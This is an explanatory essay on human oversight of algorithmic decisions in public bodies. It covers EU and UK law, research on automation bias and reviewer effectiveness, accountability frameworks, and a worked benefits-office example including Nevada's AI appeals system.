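The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than Article 22 by specifying what a reviewer needs. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most software for assessing credit, job applications and claims for public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to:

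- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the results correctly
- disregard, override or reverse a result
- stop the system

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The disability agency would probably fail this test, because its official has never seen how the program weighs the answers. The Act does not set a minimum review time, so the official would have to argue that "necessary support" includes more than four minutes for each case.

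Under the Act, some systems in the listed areas are exempt from the high-risk rules if they only carry out a preparatory task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A company that scores borrowers therefore cannot avoid the rules by arguing, as SCHUFA did, that it merely helps a bank decide.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. Governments adopted that law on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, people in the EU must rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

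### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

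This makes it much harder for organisations to avoid the restriction on automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, but the Act also weakens that restriction. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without qualifying for one of the three old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

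A person refused by an automated decision is therefore more likely to get a human review only afterwards, and only if they ask for one. Green criticises this kind of protection because many people do not know how to ask for a review or cannot manage the effort, and those who do ask may suffer the effects of a wrong decision while they wait. For example, a claimant who wins her disability benefit after six months may already have lost her home.

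The Act does not specify how much time, information or authority a person needs for their involvement to be meaningful. Green found the same gap in earlier policies. These generally stated that a reviewer should be able to override the machine, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information, but none set a standard for judging whether a particular review was good enough.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

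Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court cases and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. He sorted them into three approaches and objected to each.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override the wrong results |
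| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The usual requirements are hard to meet or do little to improve decisions |

Green first argues that governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. He cites studies in which people accepted bad advice and rejected good advice, and others in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to check. Explaining how the algorithm reached its result sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

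Working conditions can make this worse. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, observe that employees usually have no say in whether their organisation adopts a decision tool. Managers expect them to work faster with it and still hold them responsible for the results. Adensamer and colleagues also describe a 2008 laboratory study in which a fault-diagnosis program worked well for a while and then gave wrong advice. Every participant had become complacent to some extent.

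Green then argues that a promise of human review makes flawed systems easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the program's accuracy and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing. A score could tip a close case without deciding it alone, but the court would still have needed to ask whether the score was good enough to do that.

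Finally, he objects that mandatory review shifts blame to front-line staff. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

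The officers could have checked the match properly but did not, so they deserved some blame. But the department's leaders and the suppliers had chosen to use software known to perform poorly on Black faces, in the US city with the largest share of Black residents. The chief said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Only the leaders could have withdrawn it, yet the officers were the ones who faced discipline. In a settlement with Williams in 2024, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. That is a better rule for officers, though Green thinks police should not use the technology at all.

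He concludes that organisations can take credit for an algorithm when it works and blame the reviewer when it fails. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of a program that assessed jobseekers, then called the program a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Reviewers may even accept the blame. The drone overseers in the experiment by Faas and colleagues felt responsible for a crash they had no way to prevent.

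### Whether reviewers catch errors

Green's evidence goes up to 2022, and later studies support his doubts about reviewers only in part.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted the advice. They had full authority to ignore it.

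| Participants | More likely to follow an algorithm than an expert? | More likely to follow advice that fits a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes, from either source |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The researchers call following advice that fits a stereotype *selective adherence*. It would make human review harmful to some groups, because reviewers would miss errors that fit a stereotype while correcting errors about everyone else. But the evidence for it comes from members of the public, not officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants they tested were on their guard after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. This explanation is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal. The results on algorithms and experts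 are also less reassuring than they look, because people who follow both too readily would still review decisions poorly.

In a larger study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They could reject any recommendation, but they were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers needed guidance on when to override the system.

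Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult other medical sources and were free to ignore the AI's suggestions. Doctors who received sound suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 per cent. The trial was small and the cases were invented, but the doctors had more time and training than most benefit officials get.

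Reviewers have done better in some real workplaces. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a score predicting the risk to the child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

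A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, also counts against the view that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) compared bail decisions made with and without a risk score. Seeing the score did not make the decisions more accurate, but following it alone would have made them less accurate. Green had cited studies of judges who detained too many people, ignoring recommendations to release them. Both findings can be true because courts and scoring systems differ.

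Reviewers' access to information that the score left out may explain much of the difference. Allegheny's staff had the caller's account and the family's records, and a court hearing bail has the police report and the lawyers' arguments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen results when the AI was better. Reviewers are therefore least likely to help when, as Green describes, an agency buys a program because it outperforms the agency's staff.

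The order of work may also matter. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women screened for breast cancer in Germany. One feature of the AI system warned radiologists when they judged a scan normal that the system had rated suspicious, and they could reject the warning. Radiologists using the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those without it, and did not call more women back for further tests. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the radiologists chose when to use the system. It is also mainly evidence that AI can catch people's errors, rather than the reverse. But it is consistent with experiments cited by Green in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach their own view before seeing its advice. A benefit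 agency could try this by hiding the score until the official had read the file, but the official would need more than four minutes.

### Justifying the system and the reviewer beforehand

Green wants an agency to prove that both an algorithm and the proposed human review of it are suitable before it uses either, an approach he calls *institutional oversight*. He does not want governments to remove human reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

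The agency would first have to write a report showing that the algorithm is appropriate for the task. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. Whether other uses were allowed would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, including whether outsiders can examine it.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
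|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows that it helps | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows that it helps |

Deciding whether someone is too ill to hold down regular work takes considerable discretion, so the disability agency could at most use its score as an aid. It would then have to test whether human reviewers catch the score's mistakes. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and repeating them with the officials who will do the job. If officials with four minutes a file missed most of the planted errors, the agency would have to change the process or give up the program. After adopting a system, it would record overrides and check them for problems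 such as racial disparities.

The agency would then publish the report and could not go ahead until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing American procedure of publishing proposed rules and responding to public comments.

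This would change who has to answer when something goes wrong. An agency head who had signed a report saying that officials could catch the program's errors would find it harder to blame an official who missed one. It would also give claimants the evidence they need under Article 22 or the UK test, because a record of how often officials override the score would help show whether their involvement is real.

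The proposal has its own weaknesses. Agencies would test systems they already wanted to buy, and officials who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than they would in routine work. A council vote could also legitimise a bad system, much as Green says a human reviewer does, and a majority may approve software that mainly harms a minority. Independent researchers could run the tests, but small authorities might struggle to pay them.

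The AI Act adopts part of this idea. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies must carry out an assessment under Article 27 that describes how the systems could affect people's fundamental rights and the arrangements for human oversight. They must send the results to a regulator. But they do not have to show by experiment that the oversight works, and nobody has to approve the assessment before the system goes into use.

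## The Moral Agency Framework and other designs for public bodies

The AI Act makes public bodies describe how people will oversee a high-risk system, but leaves much of the design to them. Schmitz and Bryson propose three rules for that design, which they call the *Moral Agency Framework*:

1. Maintain clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that an AI system affects.
2. Make sure that people can verify the system's outputs in the setting where they use them.
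3. Introduce AI only where it does not hinder a public body's legitimacy or its stewardship.

The rules follow from a view of bureaucracy as a system for settling who is responsible for what.

### Why officials accept limits on their judgement

In Weber's ideal bureaucracy, an official carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Each official has a superior, follows written procedures and keeps records, so an outsider can trace a decision up to a minister who answers to voters. In return, officials receive benefits including protection from blame for decisions that follow the rules, a secure job and predictable promotion. Schmitz and Bryson describe these benefits as the *public service bargain*, a term from the political scientists Hood and Lodge.

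Schmitz and Bryson tie a public body's *legitimacy* to its duty to carry out the legislature's will faithfully. The body also owes the public *stewardship*, which means preserving the state's long-term ability to act for the public good. These duties can conflict. An agency that could apply any new instruction overnight would be very responsive to the legislature, but it would lose the slowness that can protect people from a reckless government. It would also cope badly with claimants whom the instructions did not cover, because nobody can write rules for every case and officials fill the gaps with their own judgement.

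Schmitz and Bryson expect agencies to face this choice rarely, because they think most are inefficient enough to improve on one aim without harming the other. They base their claim about inefficiency on older research on administration and do not measure it in any agency.

### What the rules demand

The word "just" matters as much as "clear" in the first rule. Schmitz and Bryson say a responsible person must have both room to decide and something to lose. Someone in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but no room to decide. An agency therefore can't satisfy the rule by printing an official's name on a letter that she has no power to change. The rule also covers work done by suppliers and consultants. The line of accountability can't end at the AI system, because penalties do not deter it.

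The second rule looks harder to meet, since nobody can fully follow how a large AI model reaches an answer and suppliers often hide the workings too. Schmitz and Bryson reply that officials need only do a *functional evaluation*, checking whether the output is right for the job. If a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it marked the right ones. Managers already supervise people without knowing exactly how they think. Schmitz and Bryson consider this check always feasible in a bureaucracy, as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out.

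An official can fully understand a document and still be unable to tell whether it is right. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes tests of language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models helped trace themes through a case, but they could not correctly identify which notes contained information about a family's goals, especially in complex cases. A caseworker who read only the notes a model had selected would not know what it had missed unless she read the whole file, which is the work the model was supposed to save her.

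Predictions are hard to check for a different reason. If a program forecasts that a claimant will be fit for work in a year, the official deciding the claim can't yet verify it. To check how accurate the program is, the agency would have to compare many forecasts with what later happened to the claimants.

The third rule concerns what an agency loses when it adopts AI. A program may speed up decisions but centralise them so much that the agency copes poorly with a crisis or a change of law. Schmitz and Bryson want agencies to keep enough staff, with sufficient independence and varied outlooks, to carry on when a system fails. They also suggest testing whether a hostile government could quickly turn the system against the public. These demands are sensible, but the rule includes no measure of stewardship, so an agency that wanted to buy a system could easily claim to have passed.

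### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control began as a principle for autonomous weapons, but its supporters disagreed about what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it precisely enough for engineers to use. They set two necessary conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if her belief tracks the truth, meaning that she believes it when it is true and would not have believed it had it been false.

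Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. An official who checked its results on ordinary pictures would have approved it.

A benefits program could fail in the same way. Suppose it has learned that claims with short medical letters usually fail. It might agree with officials on most past files, because people with milder illnesses often have shorter letters. To find the fault, the agency would need to alter the files:

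| Change to the file | What the program's answer should do |
|---|---|
| Shorten the letter but keep the same illness and limitations | Stay the same |
| Keep the length but make the illness much less severe | Change |

This test does not require looking inside the program, so it is compatible with Schmitz and Bryson's approach. They say that an adequate explanation should establish, among other things, stability under small changes. But their example of comparing two documents involves only the ordinary kind of check, and a public agency needs both kinds.

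Tracking does not guarantee that a system is lawful or good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. It also matters whose reasons the system tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. If managers have pressed an official to refuse more claims, a drafting program might do exactly what she asks and still work against the purpose of the benefit.

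Tracing requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Suppose a supplier's engineers know that a model overlooks evidence in long files, but assume that the agency will deal with it. The agency's director accepts responsibility for the model but believes that it reads everything. The condition fails because no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

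Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that an organisation can't meet the condition by arbitrarily naming someone. The person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do their job, as pilots do before a flight, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

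The two proposals complement each other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say more about what the responsible person must know, but their proposal allows that person to be a programmer at a private company whom no claimant can question. Schmitz and Bryson require a route from that programmer to an official who answers to elected representatives.

### Registers, logs and the duty to give reasons

Other designs start with the organisation and what it must disclose. Drawing on the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens, Cooper and colleagues ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act names an authorised entity as accountable for self-driving cars, and a public register can name who is accountable for government software.

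Existing registers usually record little more than that. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, examined 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries. Every register named the responsible organisation, but only the US inventory had a field for how to appeal, and only two registers covered risks. The US inventory also had the most fields, but agencies had completed only about 55 per cent of them on average and often left the appeals field blank.

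Registers may also leave systems out. Das and Guha compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch national register with 168 Dutch records in a European catalogue and could confirm only nine matches. Some of the mismatch probably comes from different definitions and descriptions. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) describes the Dutch register as an inventory of all government algorithms, but Pi, Li and Singh classify it as voluntary in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

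Pi and colleagues compare two compulsory registers. British central government departments must publish entries about their algorithms, but no regulator reviews the entries and there is no penalty for leaving one out. China's system covers private companies that offer services to the public. It publishes much less, but a company that fails to register can be barred from launching its service. A public body could combine the two by publishing a full entry and forbidding staff to use a system until an outside regulator had accepted it.

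A register describes a system in general, but a claimant needs to know what happened in her case. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *about* a system, such as test results and staff manuals, which mainly show what should happen, from records *from* it, such as its output on a particular day, which mainly show what did happen. Software can log most actions automatically, but people have to write down their reasons for taking them.

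A duty to give reasons requires the agency to turn these records into an explanation the claimant can challenge. Language models complicate this duty because they can write a convincing justification for almost any decision. A refusal letter might give reasons that the official did not have in mind when she refused the claim.

### A benefits office that drafts refusals with AI

Suppose the disability agency from the first section drops its scoring program and buys a language model to draft refusal letters. The agency refuses 2,000 claims a month. An official has 30 minutes to read each file and records a provisional decision with her main reason. If she intends to refuse, the model drafts a letter that cites a page of the file for every fact. She then checks the draft against those pages.

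The agency could divide the responsibilities as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who sets the rule? | The legislature sets the legal test. The agency's director signs the guidance that the model follows, and the supplier needs her approval to change the model |
| Who may override? | The official can rewrite or discard any draft, or grant the benefit, without asking a supervisor |
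| What does the agency log? | The model version, the draft, the official's edits, the time she spent, her provisional decision and her final reasons |
| Who signs? | The official signs each refusal. Every three months, the director signs a public statement that the model is fit for use and that officials have enough time |
| Who hears the appeal? | An independent tribunal that decides the claim afresh and can see the log |
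| What triggers suspension? | Officials miss more than four of 40 planted errors in a month, or the supplier changes the model without approval |

An auditor who does not report to the director plants the errors, stops those letters before they go out and orders any suspension, because a director who chose the model and promised savings would have a reason to keep it running.

For example, an official provisionally decides to refuse a benefit to a claimant with multiple sclerosis because she had a part-time job last spring. The model's draft adds that her consultant considers her able to work. The official opens the cited page and reads that she can work on good days but has three or four bad days a week. She couldn't hold down regular work with that many bad days, so the official discards the draft and grants the benefit.

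Suppose the official signs without opening the page. The claimant appeals, and the tribunal sees from the log that the official spent four minutes on the file. If the official had 30 minutes available, most of the fault is hers. If the director had cut the allowance to four minutes, the director signed a false statement and should answer for the refusal. If the only record were the signature on the letter, it would have pointed to the official in both cases.

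Planted errors reveal only the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of, and many wrongly refused claimants never appeal. The auditor could therefore take 50 refusals a month and ask a second official to decide them without seeing the first decision or the draft. Some disagreements would not be errors, because two careful officials may differ about a borderline claimant. Kozlovski argues that the relevant reasons sometimes fail to single out one best decision. Before introducing the model, the agency would need to measure how often officials disagreed, then watch for an increase afterwards.

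*Who Can Say No?* (2026) is about companies that develop the most advanced AI, but its test for an adequate answer to public concerns also suggests what the agency should publish. The test has four parts: a named person who made the decision, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. The paper argues that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The agency could report how many provisional refusals became awards, and switch the model off for one week a year to check that officials can still write the letters themselves.

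### Cost and delay

Reading each file properly, for 30 minutes instead of four, adds about 870 hours of work a month for 2,000 refusals, or roughly six full-time officials. The agency might then find that the model saves no money, which would be a good reason not to buy it. But hiring six officials would still be worthwhile if four minutes is too short to judge a claim. Delay also harms claimants, who may run out of money while they wait, so a slower process is not necessarily safer.

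Nevada is trying a similar system for unemployment benefit appeals. Its employment agency began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The software compares the transcript of a hearing with the law and earlier cases and recommends a decision, which an appeals referee checks. If the referee agrees, they sign it off. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI* reports that otherwise staff revise the document and the agency investigates what went wrong.

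An official told The Nevada Independent that an employee takes three hours on average to review a hearing and write a ruling, while the AI takes five minutes. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes a critic who said the state would save this time only if the human review was "very cursory". How far that is true depends on how employees spend the three hours, because the software can save writing time but a careful referee still has to weigh the evidence. Nevada had more than 40,000 appeals waiting when it announced the plan, so referees were likely to feel pressure to approve drafts quickly.

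### Compliance on paper

An agency can keep every record in the table without giving anyone real control. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, makes this point about emergency teams that work with drones. Organisations turn principles such as meaningful human control into logs, checklists and on-screen prompts, which leaves operators formally responsible but may remove any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

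Staff may also change their behaviour to look good in the records. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed on them. If the benefits agency judges officials by how long they keep a file open, some will leave files open without reading them. Results from planted errors are harder to fake because the official has to find the mistake. The agency should still use these results mainly to judge the process, since officials who fear punishment for every miss may start rejecting sound drafts.

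### Suppliers and many hands

Schmitz and Bryson warn that a supplier could go bankrupt, lose interest in a product or exploit a government's dependence to make demands. Nevada's software runs on Vertex AI, a Google cloud service. Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* reports that the contract denies Google access to information that identifies claimants and bars it from using their confidential data for other purposes. Those terms protect privacy but do not guarantee that the model will stay available or unchanged.

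An agency has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. Mateen (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, proposes making human oversight a requirement of the purchase, including the points at which a person must authorise a decision. The benefits agency could also demand notice of any change to the model, access to test results and the right to keep its logs if it leaves the supplier. A small agency may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, and the director should then be more cautious about signing that the model is fit for use.

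Contracts and signatures do not remove the problem of many hands. The director's signature gives claimants someone to question, but it would be unfair to blame her for a defect the supplier hid. She answers for the decision to use the model and for the checks on it, and the supplier should answer to her for the defect.

### Missing evidence of results

There seems to be no published trial of the Moral Agency Framework, and Schmitz and Bryson's paper is a theoretical argument. Research on registers covers their contents and operation, and Pi and colleagues say they do not assess whether registers are effective. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) evaluates control over partly automated cars by combining drivers' behaviour with their questionnaire answers. A benefits office would need different measures, such as how many errors officials catch.

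Nevada's results are not yet good evidence either. The state's own account, NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described early results as "nothing short of transformational" and claimed response times had fallen by up to 75 per cent. Six months later, Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the state was still rolling out the US$2.6 million system after disappointing accuracy delayed it. Response times also don't measure whether the decisions were right.

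A useful trial would randomly assign appeals to referees with and without the software. Independent referees who did not know which decisions had involved AI would review a sample from each group, including cases where the claimant lost and did not contest the decision. The state could also vary the time allowed for each review to find out how much checking is needed to catch the software's mistakes.
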